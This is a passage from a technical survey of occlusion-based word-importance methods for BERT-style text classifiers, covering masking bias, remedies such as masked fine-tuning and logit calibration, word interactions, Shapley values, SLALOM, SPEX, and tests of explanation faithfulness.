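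Pham and colleagues' figures can't show how fast the problem grows for spans, because LIME deletes scattered words, whereas masking a phrase leaves the rest of the sentence whole. The pattern of removal may well matter, since *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that removing random patches from images reduced accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first, and suggests that the shape of the mask contributes to the bias.

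### Training the classifier on masked texts

The most direct remedy is to make masked texts familiar to the model, which Hase and colleagues do with counterfactual training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but with random tokens removed. Each copy keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the original tokens. They choose the tokens at random because computing real explanations during training would take too many model runs.

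When Hase and colleagues then removed words from test texts, these classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. Both kinds of classifier received the same remaining words, so the difference in accuracy is close to a direct measurement of the effect of unfamiliarity. The gap for one masked word is probably much smaller, because 22.9 points was the largest gap and the experiment removed at least a fifth of the words.

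The method lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it removes all influence of the random seed. The training copies also lack at least half their tokens, so a leave-one-out input, with only one word missing, falls between the complete texts and the copies and resembles neither exactly.

Masked fine-tuning, which Madsen and colleagues introduced, fixes that problem. It leaves half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. It also checks progress on both complete and masked validation texts, so that training doesn't stop before the model has learned to handle masks.

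Madsen and colleagues tested this training method with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts. Training took roughly twice as many passes over the data. Some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to converge on two artificial question-answering tasks, up to three out of five. Masking every training text, instead of leaving half of them complete, lowered accuracy on complete texts and made failed runs frequent.

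Their clearest evidence of unfamiliarity comes from texts with every token masked. These inputs contain no information except their length, so a classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so it must have been responding to the masks. Masked fine-tuning raised its accuracy to the level of that guess.

Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test to check whether a masked text produces internal activations similar to those from masked validation texts. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with only 7,542 training examples, they suspect that ordinary fine-tuning was too short for the model to forget the mask token completely. If so, a lightly fine-tuned classifier may give more trustworthy masked scores than a heavily fine-tuned one. The test can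 only provide evidence that a text is unfamiliar, so passing it doesn't prove that the text is familiar.

Madsen and colleagues argue that occlusion is valid only after masked fine-tuning. They did not compare scores from models with and without it, because they consider their test meaningless when masks are unfamiliar to the model. Their claim is plausible for long spans, but it seems too strong for single words, given the small losses Pham and colleagues report.

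Training on masked texts also changes what the score means. The masked copies keep their original labels, so the best a classifier can do is predict the probability of each label given the words it can still use. Input marginalization computes this average using BERT, whereas here the classifier has to learn it. An ideal classifier would also give "hot" in "hot air balloons" a score close to zero. A real classifier probably won't infer every missing word, but the better it handles gaps, the less importance it will give to predictable words.

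*Explaining by Removing* supports this kind of removal because the resulting predictions are consistent with a probability distribution over complete texts. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes a rival view from the theory of causality. On that view, removing a word is an intervention that should break its links with the other words, so the remaining words shouldn't help fill the gap. Training can make masks familiar, but it doesn't settle which view is right.

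### Correcting the logits of a frozen classifier

Many people can't retrain the classifier they want to explain. For them, Sridhar and colleagues offer MCal, which leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its logits with a small formula:

R(z) = Wz + b.

Here z is the list of logits, W is a square matrix of weights and b adds a constant to each logit. For a classifier with two classes, W and b contain six numbers in total. To fit them, MCal runs the classifier on masked texts and adjusts W and b so that the corrected logits predict the class that the classifier gave to the complete text, so it needs no human labels. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In a test with different amounts of data, each fit took at most five seconds. If masking always lowers the "positive" logit by 1.0, for example, MCal can add 1.0 back.

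Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate W and b for each masking rate, because the bias usually depends on how much of the input is missing. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proposes a related correction, ReCalX, which makes the model's confidence more reliable on altered inputs but doesn't target the skew towards one class.

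The *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* preprint reports the remaining bias on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, averaged over masking rates from 0% to 90%.

| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuning on altered texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocking attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

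If a model chose four answers equally often on complete texts, a bias of 0.161 would mean that one answer had grown from 25% to about 52% of its predictions. MCal removes nearly all of this skew, but it had an advantage over fine-tuning because it used a separate correction for each masking rate, while one fine-tuned model covered them all. With a single correction, MCal typically did worse than fine-tuning.

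These results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model, with each missing word replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". No BERT-style classifier with [MASK] was tested. BERT's pretraining included a symbol for hidden words and Llama's did not, so the starting bias may be smaller in BERT. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning on altered texts would do as poorly in BERT, since it worked well for Hase and colleagues and for Madsen and colleagues.

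Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, because correcting the output is enough to remove it. The evidence supports this for the skew between classes, but it doesn't show that the corrected prediction for each text is right, since the measure only counts how often each class is predicted. After they calibrated GPT-4o-mini on a question about the side effects of a cancer drug, the explanation gave more weight to "hematuria", a typical sign of the correct answer. That makes the explanation more convincing to a doctor, but they acknowledge that further tests are needed to show whether it describes the model better.

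For the logit-difference score, there is a further difficulty that follows from the formula. If the same correction applies to the complete and the masked text, the difference between the two is

(Wz(x) + b) − (Wz(x\S) + b) = W(z(x) − z(x\S)).

The constant b cancels, so the score keeps the bias that b was meant to remove. Fitting a separate correction for each masking rate avoids this, but at a rate of 0%, the target is always the class that already has the highest logit, so scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. Their size then depends on when the fitting stops, and the difference between them and a masked text's logits has no clear scale. The masking rates are also too far apart for leave-one-out on long texts. One masked word in a 200-word review is only 0.5% of the text, so the nearest correction is the one for unmasked texts.

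MCal therefore suits LIME, which compares many copies of the text with large masked portions of varying size, better than it suits leave-one-out. For spans, a simpler version may work better. It would fix W at the identity, fit only b, separately for each number of masks, and apply the correction only to the masked runs. This would remove the average shift in the logits at each span length and leave the logits of the complete text unchanged, but it would need testing on BERT.

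Retraining and calibration both have the drawback that the explanation describes an altered model. Sridhar and colleagues write that MCal "fundamentally alters a pretrained base classifier", even though its weights stay frozen. A retrained classifier can agree with the old one on almost every complete text and still rely on different words. If a company retrains its toxicity filter, importance scores from the new filter are weak evidence about why the old one blocked a message last week.

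Hase et al. and Madsen et al. avoid the mismatch by explaining the same model that makes the decisions. This requires planning for explanations before deployment. If the filter is already in use and cannot be changed, the safest option is to mask short spans, compare them only with spans of the same length, and treat the sign of any small score as unknown.

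## Redundant and interacting words

Leave-one-out scores could mislead even if the classifier handled masks perfectly, because each score comes from masking one word while all the others stay in place. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough to give the predicted class a logit of 4. With both masked, the logit is 0. Masking either word alone leaves the logit at 4 because the other is still there, so both words score 0, although masking them together gives a score of 4. Someone reading the word scores would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored both words.

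This redundancy also occurs in models that process images. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Intermediate States* that removing one image token barely changed a multimodal model's output, so they removed blocks of nine.

Negation causes the opposite problem. Suppose the logit of "positive" for a review containing "not bad" is 2. It drops to −3 with "not" masked, and to 0 with "bad" masked or with both masked. "Not" then scores 5 and "bad" scores 2, for a total of 7, but the phrase scores only 2. "Not" scores so highly because masking it leaves "bad" without its negation, which lowers the logit to −3, compared with 0 when both words are masked.

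The interaction of two parts S and T measures this mismatch:

I(S, T) = Δ_S + Δ_T − Δ_{S∪T},

where Δ_S is the logit-difference score of S. It is −4 for "superb" and "brilliant" and +5 for "not" and "bad". A negative interaction means that the separate scores understate the joint effect, and a positive one means that they overstate it. The score of a two-word span equals the sum of its words' scores only when the interaction is zero. Computing it takes four runs: the full text, each part masked, and both parts masked.

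Jin and colleagues define the interaction as the importance of a phrase minus the summed importance of its parts. Leave-one-out scores would give 2 − 7 = −5, which has the wrong sign, but the definition requires that the importance of one part not depend on the other. With "bad" already masked, masking "not" does not change the logit, so "not" scores 0. With "not" already masked, masking "bad" raises the logit by 3, so "bad" scores −3. The interaction is then 2 − (0 − 3) = 5, the same as above.

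Testing pairs can miss redundancy among three or more words. If the first review also contains "wonderful" and any one of the three words is enough for the full effect, every word, pair and pairwise interaction scores 0. Only masking all three words reveals the effect.

Mask tokens can also create interactions through their own effect on the logit. If masking lowers the logit by 1.0 no matter how many tokens are masked, every interaction rises by 1.0. If each mask lowers the logit by the same amount, the interactions don't change.

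### A real example, in probabilities and in log-odds

*CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021), a paper on attacking text classifiers, gives the example "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife," classified by a convolutional network trained on film reviews. The log-odds below are calculated from the paper's probabilities for the original label.

| Masked words | Probability | Log-odds | Fall in log-odds |
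|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 3.18 | |
| taxes | 0.71 | 0.90 | 2.28 |
| year's | 0.84 | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| ex-wife | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
| taxes, year's | 0.62 | 0.49 | 2.69 |
| taxes, ex-wife | 0.49 | −0.04 | 3.22 |

Masking the two highest-scoring words, "taxes" and "year's", doesn't change the prediction. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife" does, although "ex-wife" has the lowest score of the three. In log-odds, "taxes" and "year's" have an interaction of +1.11, so masking "year's" has little further effect once "taxes" is masked, which makes sense for two words of one phrase. "Taxes" and "ex-wife" have an interaction of only +0.25, so their effects are almost independent.

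Measured in probabilities, the interaction of "taxes" and "ex-wife" is −0.14, which looks like redundancy but is only an effect of saturation. Log-odds remove this false redundancy. They don't remove the apparent redundancy of "superb" and "brilliant", because there the logit itself no longer changes with further praise.

### Shapley values

A common repair is to average a word's effect over many contexts instead of measuring it only in the full text. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, does this as follows:

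1. Mask every word being scored.
2. Reveal the words one at a time, recording how much the logit rises with each.
3. Repeat for every possible order and average each word's rises.

"Superb" adds 4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after "brilliant", so its Shapley value is the average, 2. "Brilliant" has the same value. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after "bad", which averages to 2.5. "Bad" adds −3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after "not", which averages to −0.5. In both examples the values sum to the score of the whole span. With two parts, the Shapley value of S is Δ_S − I/2, so each part gets half of the interaction.

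The redundant words now get credit, but the averages hide why. These three classifiers all have a logit of 4 on the full text and 0 with both words masked:

| How the classifier uses two words | Leave-one-out scores | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 and 0 | −4 | 2 and 2 |
| Each word adds 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Both words are necessary | 4 and 4 | +4 | 2 and 2 |

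If someone deletes one word to get a blocked message past a toxicity filter, the deletion does nothing in the first case and removes the entire effect in the last. The −0.5 for "bad" is also hard to use, because the word's effect is −3 in one context and +2 in the other.

Exact Shapley values require running the classifier on every subset of words, which is more than a million runs for 20 words. Estimates use far fewer runs, but most of the subsets they test leave out many words at once, which makes the inputs less familiar to the classifier.

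### Why attention makes redundancy likely

An attention head computes a weighted average and not a sum. Take a simplified classifier with one head, where word i has attention weight α_i and a value v_i, a single number that says which log-odds the word would produce alone. The output is F = Σ α_i v_i. If word i disappears, the remaining words share its weight in proportion to their own, and the output becomes (F − α_i v_i)/(1 − α_i). The leave-one-out score is therefore

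Δ_i = α_i (v_i − F) / (1 − α_i).

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) uses this expression to connect its method to Shapley values. A word scores above zero only if its value is higher than the current output. If "decent" has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.2 in a review with an output of 3, it scores −0.5, even though it is praise and would produce a positive prediction alone.

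The same averaging produces redundancy. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" each have a value of 4 and an unnormalised weight of 10. The other words have a value of 0 and a combined weight of 0.8. The output is 80/20.8 = 3.85. Blocking attention to "superb" leaves 40/10.8 = 3.70, so "superb" scores 0.14. Blocking attention to both leaves 0, so the pair scores 3.85.

A mask token changes the result because it can attract attention. If [MASK] has a value of 0 and a weight of 5, masking "superb" gives 40/15.8 = 2.53 and a score of 1.31, about nine times as high. Masking the pair still gives a score of 3.85. Redundancy looks much milder with the mask token only because the token takes attention away from the remaining praise.

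A real BERT has many heads and layers, and each layer also adds a token's input vector to the attention output, so these formulas are only a guide.

### A proof that attention is not additive

Leemann and colleagues prove a stronger claim, that a transformer can't behave like an additive model, in which every word has a fixed score and the output is the sum of the scores. The proof for one layer uses a text that repeats a single word:

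1. Without position embeddings, every copy of the word has the same vector, and therefore the same query, key and value.
2. All copies get equal attention, so with k copies each has a weight of 1/k.
3. The average of k identical values is that value, whatever k is.
4. The rest of the network receives the same numbers for one copy as for ten, so it produces the same output.
5. In an additive model, an extra copy changes the output by that copy's score. The two can agree only if every copy after the first has a score of zero.

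The result holds even for additive models in which a word's score depends on its position. The only exceptions are classifiers whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The argument extends to deeper networks by induction. If every token has the same vector going into a layer, and that vector doesn't depend on the text's length, the same is true of the layer's output.

The proof makes two assumptions that do not hold for a working BERT. First, it omits position embeddings, which could in principle reveal the number of copies. Leemann and colleagues respond that the layers after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which they consider impossible for networks of realistic size. That argument is weaker than the proof, because an additive function is much simpler than an arbitrary list of texts and outputs. Second, the proof treats [CLS] as an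 ordinary word, but every real BERT input starts with it. If all tokens get equal attention, the repeated word's share grows from a half to two thirds to three quarters as the number of copies rises from one to three, which gives the network some information about that number.

Leemann and colleagues ran their experiments on unmodified models with position embeddings. They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5 and drew each label from the summed weights, so the correct rule was exactly additive. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts, then gave them the word "perfect" repeated several times. A simple fully connected network followed the rising sum of the weights fairly well. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers didn't help.

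The log-odds from a four-layer BERT show what this does to occlusion:

| Text | BERT's log-odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

Deleting either copy from "perfect perfect" gives a score of 0, so the redundancy in the first toy example also occurs in a trained network. An additive model fitted to the first four rows assigns no effect to a second "perfect", so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but the actual value is 0.0.

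Leemann and colleagues conclude that a single score per word can't describe a transformer well. Each leave-one-out score is still the correct effect of removing that one word, but the sum of the five highest scores doesn't predict the effect of removing all five words.

### Two scores per word

Their alternative, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), gives each token two numbers. The value v is the log-odds the token produces alone, and the importance s determines how much weight it gets among other tokens:

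F(t) = Σ_i α_i v(t_i), with α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j)).

If "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "worst" has a value of −2.6 and their importances are equal, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to BERT's 0.0. It also predicts 2.5 for "perfect" repeated any number of times.

In theory, a text with 20 different tokens needs only 39 runs, 20 to get each token's value and 19 on pairs to get the importances. Because this is numerically unstable, Leemann and colleagues instead fit the values and importances to 5,000 runs. Their faster version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, and their more accurate one uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted. At this sample size, the faster version took about 2 seconds per text and the more accurate one about 4, compared with 4 for LIME and 12 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

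One test of SLALOM deleted up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. The more accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. Its advantage in ranking words was much smaller. In a test that deletes words in order of their scores, it scored 0.023 on BERT, against 0.024 for LIME and 0.026 for SHAP, where lower is better. SLALOM's extra number per word therefore seems to help mostly with predicting the size of a change.

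The evidence comes from small models, with two layers in the film-review classifiers and six in the restaurant-review classifiers. On the artificial additive texts, a linear model's error was about 3.6 times SLALOM's for a one-layer BERT but 2.4 times for a twelve-layer one, so SLALOM may fit full-size encoders less well.

SLALOM also can't represent negation, because its prediction is a weighted average, which always lies between the values it averages. In the "not bad" example, "bad" gives −3 without "not", and "not" gives 0 without "bad". SLALOM's prediction for the two together must therefore lie between −3 and 0, but the actual logit is 2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method works on tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

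### Masking more than one unit

Other methods deal with interactions by masking several words at once. The table shows how much compute each one needs and whether its result is still a logit difference.

| Method | Model runs | Result | Logit difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase scores with sampled context | 40 per phrase | Average change in the class's logit | Yes |
| Smallest set that flips the prediction | Many, to train a search model | A set of words | No, but one extra run gives the set's score |
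| Learned masks | Many in training, then one per text | Probability of keeping each word | No |
| Keeping only the target word | One per distinct word | Confidence in the class | No, but it can become one |

**Phrase scores with sampled context.** Jin and colleagues' Sampling and Occlusion method scores a phrase in many possible contexts. A language model trained on the classifier's training texts rewrites the ten words next to the phrase 20 times. For each version, the classifier runs once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place. The score is the average difference in the logit. If "brilliant" is near "superb", most of the rewritten texts won't contain it, so "superb" gets a high score. If "brilliant" is in a different part of the review, it stays in place, and "superb" can still get a low score.

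Scoring all 39 words and phrases in the parse of a 20-word sentence takes 1,560 runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Jin and colleagues tested the scores on BERT with film-review sentences, comparing word scores with the weights of a model that only counts words, and phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings.

| Method | Correlation for words | Correlation for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 |
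| Blocking attention to everything except the phrase and [CLS] | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The improvement is large, but both standards describe what a word or phrase means in general, so a method that averages over contexts will naturally match them better than one that measures a single context. The results show that the scores reflect typical sentiment, but they are weaker evidence about why BERT classified a particular sentence as it did. On a relation-extraction task, the improvement was smaller, from 0.76 with ordinary occlusion to 0.80.

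Li and colleagues look for the fewest words whose removal changes the predicted label. This handles redundancy well. If the competing class has a logit of 1, the smallest set for the first toy example must include both "superb" and "brilliant". In the second example, masking either "not" or "bad" is enough, so there are two smallest sets, and a search that returns only one gives an incomplete explanation.

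An exact search has to try every combination of words, so Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second network that decides whether to remove each word. The reward is 1/|D| if removing the set D changes the label and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for switching often between keeping and removing, which favours whole phrases. On hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location, the network found phrases about the right aspect, but for one classifier it sometimes also removed passages about other aspects. They show only selected examples, and the classifiers were recurrent and memory networks from 2016.

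A simpler search masks the highest-scoring word, scores the remaining words again and repeats. Chen and Liu found that this raised the success rate of attacks from 67% to 78% compared with ranking the words once, but it needed 253 queries per successful attack instead of 102. Rescoring also reveals redundancy, because "brilliant" scores 4 once "superb" is masked. But both words score 0 at first, so the first step can't distinguish them from filler words.

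**Learned masks.** De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object to searches for small sets of words because a model may have used a word even if it can be dropped, a problem which they call hindsight bias. They trained a network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exact search kept a single 8, which was enough to preserve the answer, but the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right more than 99% of the time.

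Their method, DiffMask, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and save the vectors from every layer.
2. For each layer, a small network reads the vectors up to that layer and decides which tokens to keep. A token is gone as soon as one layer votes to drop it.
3. Replace the dropped tokens with a learned vector and run the classifier again.
4. Train the small networks to drop as many tokens as possible while the output distribution stays within a set distance of the original.

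The keep-or-drop decisions are random during training so that gradients can be computed through them. A token's final score is the probability of keeping it. Because the small networks must predict these decisions from the model's own vectors across a whole dataset, they can't search each text for a subset that happens to preserve the prediction. With a BERT sentiment classifier, DiffMask dropped 46% of the input tokens, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed only from 37.9 to 38.3.

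DiffMask doesn't fully solve redundancy, because its training objective still rewards dropping "brilliant" if the vectors reveal that "superb" is enough. Its scores also have no sign, so they don't indicate which class a word supports.

Chen and Liu's method, CRank, reverses leave-one-out by masking everything except the target word. It puts three masks on each side of the word and records the classifier's confidence in the original label. The surrounding masks are always the same, so an attacker can reuse a word's score in every text that contains it. This reduced the average number of queries from 102 to 25, while the success rate fell from 67% to 66%. They tested it on convolutional and recurrent networks, not on BERT.

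For an explanation, it is better to keep the original text's length and record the logit. Subtracting the logit of the fully masked text then gives a logit difference, which is 4 for both "superb" and "brilliant", 0 for "not" and −3 for "bad". Comparing it with the leave-one-out score is useful, because

(leave-one-out score) − (score with only this word visible) = I(word, rest of the text).

For a 200-word review, this takes 402 runs. It flags every word that depends strongly on the others, even if the word's redundant partners are several sentences away, but it doesn't identify those partners. The inputs with one visible word are also extremely different from most classifiers' training data, and a similar baseline did poorly in Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT, which is a reason for caution.

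### Finding interactions in long texts

A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words. Testing only pairs of words at most four places apart leaves 790, which would catch most negations but miss praise repeated in different sentences. There are far too many larger groups to test one by one.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid testing them individually. They mask many words at once, record the logit of "positive" from a fine-tuned DistilBERT, and write the logit as a sum over sets of words:

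z(M) = Σ_T (−1)^{|M∩T|} F(T).

Here M is the set of masked words, and the coefficient F(T) measures how much the words in T matter jointly. For a two-word text, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction I, so it is −1 for "superb" and "brilliant" and 1.25 for "not" and "bad". In longer texts, it is a quarter of the interaction averaged over every way of masking the other words.

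SPEX works because only a few coefficients are large. Kang and colleagues choose the masking patterns using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. They can then work out which sets of words caused the changes in the logit. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, whereas SPEX identified them as a pair. SPEX handles texts of about 1,000 units, while earlier interaction methods reached about 20.

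The cost is high, at about 20,000 runs for a 100-word text. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced it by roughly a factor of ten. They noticed that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same words. When they took the strongest interactions and removed one word from each, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so their method has three main steps:

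1. Mask random sets of words, on average half of the text, and record the logit each time.
2. Fit a series of small decision trees to predict the logit from the masking pattern.
3. Convert the trees into coefficients F(T) and keep the largest, of which about 200 are enough.

Butler and colleagues tested how well their fitted model predicted DistilBERT's logit on new masked copies of film reviews of 256 to 512 words. It beat a linear model with one weight per word, which stopped improving as they added more runs. This gap is direct evidence that interactions between words matter in a BERT-style classifier. For a 256-word review, they use 4,096 to 16,384 runs, while leave-one-out needs 257, so the method suits detailed study of a few texts.

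*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, a 2026 evaluation, considers SPEX easy to transfer to other models but notes that it has been tested on only a few datasets. The evaluation also questions the comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked a flat list of relevant text, not combinations.

With masked classifiers, both methods learn from texts with about half the words missing, and the accuracy test uses the same kind of text. An interaction that is strong in these texts may be weak in the complete review, and part of it may come from DistilBERT's response to so many masks. Checking a pair suggested by the search takes only the four runs that define I(S, T), which show whether the two words interact in the complete review.

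## Testing whether the scores are faithful and stable

Importance methods can disagree about a single prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) applied four common methods to a BERT classifier's prediction on one film review. One method gave the name "eastwood" its highest score, two gave it their lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to people's names wouldn't know which method to believe.

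The developer needs a faithful method, one whose scores reflect what the model used and not just what looks plausible to people. Nobody has a list of the words BERT used, so every test of faithfulness needs a substitute for the right answer and depends on an assumption.

| Test | What the tester does | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Removes words from the most to the least important and tracks the probability of the class | The probability falls because information is missing, not because the input is strange |
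| Comprehensiveness | Removes only the top words and measures the fall | The same |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the top words and measures the fall | The classifier handles fragments sensibly |
| Remove-and-retrain | Deletes the top words from the whole dataset and trains a new classifier | The new classifier relies on the same words as the old one |
| Human highlights | Compares the top words with words that people marked | The classifier uses the evidence that people use |
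| Random weights | Replaces trained weights with random ones and recomputes the scores | Good scores change when the weights change |
| Planted cue | Adds an artificial token that decides the label, then checks whether the method finds it | A method that finds artificial cues also finds natural ones |

### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To draw a deletion curve, the tester removes the highest-ranked word, reads the probability of the predicted class, removes the next word as well, and so on. If S_i is the set of the i highest-ranked words, the average fall over N steps is

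(1/N) Σ_i [p_c(x) − p_c(x\S_i)].

Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, often at a few fixed levels. Hase and colleagues remove 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and a larger fall is better. For sufficiency, they keep those shares and remove everything else, and a smaller fall is better. In the review of the charmless script, masking "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.43, so an explanation that names only this word has a comprehensiveness of 0.56. If the classifier still gave "positive" a probability of 0.97 with every other word masked, the sufficiency would be 0.02.

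*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reverses the usual meanings of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It describes sufficiency as the change after removing the top token and comprehensiveness as the change after removing everything around it.

Both measures are still used for current language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes them for the top 10% to 50% of tokens, on 200 texts per dataset.

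Removing spans usually lowers the predicted probability more than removing single words, because it removes more text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore removes the same number of tokens from a given text for every method, and adds a baseline that removes randomly chosen tokens. It also counts label changes instead of measuring falls in probability. Label changes are easy to interpret, but counting them ignores a word whose removal lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.55.

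### Tests that resemble the score

Leave-one-out has a built-in advantage on a deletion curve. It ranks words by how much removing each one lowers the output, so no other ranking can beat it at the first step if the test removes words the same way and measures the same output. In a test that stops after removing 20% of a 20-word review, that step is one of only four.

Pham and colleagues showed how much the results of a faithfulness test depend on the way it removes words. They ranked words with input marginalization, which averages over substitutes from BERT, and with three versions of leave-one-out. They then removed up to 20% of the tokens and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. One test deleted the words, and the other replaced each word with BERT's most likely suggestion.

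| Ranking | SST-2, test deletes | SST-2, test refills | e-SNLI, test deletes | e-SNLI, test refills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.4732 | 0.4922 | 0.3912 | 0.2816 |
| Leave-one-out, deleting | 0.4241 | 0.5065 | 0.2506 | 0.3328 |
| Leave-one-out, [PAD] | 0.4374 | 0.4970 | 0.2798 | 0.3240 |
| Leave-one-out, [UNK] | 0.4464 | 0.5047 | 0.3742 | 0.3636 |

Deleting words scored better than input marginalization when the test deleted words, but worse when the test refilled the gaps. On SST-2, the pattern was the same when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words instead of BERT. Kim and colleagues reported only the refilling test and left plain deletion out of the comparison, so their conclusion that input marginalization was better gives little evidence about which scores are more faithful.

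The same problem affects the masked logit difference. If both the score and the test use mask tokens, a good result is partly due to the shared method. Computing the scores with mask tokens and testing them with blocked attention, or the reverse, would reduce this advantage but not remove it, since both procedures hide one word and leave the rest in place.

Hase and colleagues tested a method they call random search, which draws random sets of words of the permitted size, measures the sufficiency or comprehensiveness of each, and keeps the best set. The benchmark typically limited each method to 1,000 passes through the model. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points.

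LIME's loss to random search is less serious than it sounds, because random search runs the test itself hundreds of times and reports its best result, while LIME uses its runs to fit a linear model that isn't designed to maximise sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search on three of five datasets with ordinary classifiers. The only method that consistently beat random search was another search method, which starts from random sets and keeps improving them with small changes.

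The benchmark is more informative about the classifiers than about the explanation methods. On SNLI, random search had a sufficiency of −1.5 points with an ordinarily fine-tuned classifier, so the classifier was slightly more confident about a fragment containing at most half of the words than about the full text. When Hase and colleagues also trained classifiers on texts with missing words, the sufficiency was 15.4. On BoolQ, the same change in training reduced the comprehensiveness of random search from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find fragments that push an ordinary classifier's confidence to 0 or 1, because such fragments are unfamiliar to it. A very high comprehensiveness score can therefore be a sign that the classifier handles missing words badly.

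Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked inputs so that masked text would be familiar to the model. They then tested each importance ranking by comparing it with random masking. A higher score means a more faithful ranking.

| Score | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
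| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |

Signed leave-one-out is far ahead on SST-2 and level with Integrated Gradients on bAbI-2. Without signs, its lead on SST-2 shrinks to about three points, and on bAbI-2 it is slightly behind. Madsen and colleagues expected masking-based scores to do well because they benefit from the classifier's ability to handle masks. But the test also masks tokens, so some of the circularity remains. The result does show that, in a classifier that can handle masks, masking words one at a time predicts the effect of masking many of them fairly well.

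### Removing words and training again

Remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and co-authors proposed for images, avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the altered data. The tester computes scores for every text, deletes the top-ranked words from the training and test sets, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the top-ranked words were the important ones, accuracy should fall a lot.

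Pham and colleagues did this on SST-2 with five new classifiers for each setting. Accuracy on the original texts was 92.62%.

| Words removed | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | Random words | p-value for the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| 20% | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| 30% | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |

Both methods were clearly better than random, but neither was clearly better than the other. Leave-one-out was ahead at 10% (p = 0.037), but there was no significant difference at any level when the experiment was repeated with BERT refilling the gaps. The 10% result is weak evidence because it is one of six comparisons, and a standard correction for six tests would raise its p-value to about 0.22.

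Madsen and colleagues object to retraining because the new classifier is not the one whose decisions need explaining, and because the deletions leak the correct label. For instance, if the words deleted from every positive review are praise, the remaining text will contain mostly complaints, and the new classifier can learn that complaints mean "positive". Its accuracy would then stay high even though the scores had identified the right words.

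Redundancy can also keep accuracy high after retraining. If deletion removes "superb" but leaves "brilliant", the new classifier can learn the task from "brilliant". High accuracy can mean that the ranking was wrong or that the texts repeat the same evidence. Madsen and colleagues separated these two cases in earlier work by recomputing the scores after each round of deletion, which takes even more computation.

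### Agreement with people

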